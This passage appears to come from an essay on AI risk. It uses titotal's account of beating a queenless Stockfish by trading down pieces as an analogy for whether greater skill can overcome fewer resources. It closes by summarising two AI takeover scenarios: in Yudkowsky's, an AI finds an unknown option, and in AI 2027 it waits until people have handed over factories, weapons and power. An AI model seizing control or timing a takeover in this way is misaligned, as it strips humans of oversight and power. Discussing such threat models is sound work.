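Chess also has fixed rules and equal armies. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal describes playing the chess engine Stockfish after removing its queen. Counting a queen as nine points and a pawn as one, titotal began with 39 points of material against 30. Trading off all the bishops and knights left 27 against 18, which raised the advantage from 30% to 50% and left Stockfish fewer pieces with which to set traps. Stockfish still won a piece now and then, but it lost the game. A large advantage in skill can fail to make up for a shortage of resources, and a weaker player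 who knows this can simplify the game on purpose.

People now own nearly all the factories, weapons and power stations. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI takes over despite this by finding an option that nobody knew existed. In *AI 2027*, it doesn't attack until people have handed over most of these assets.
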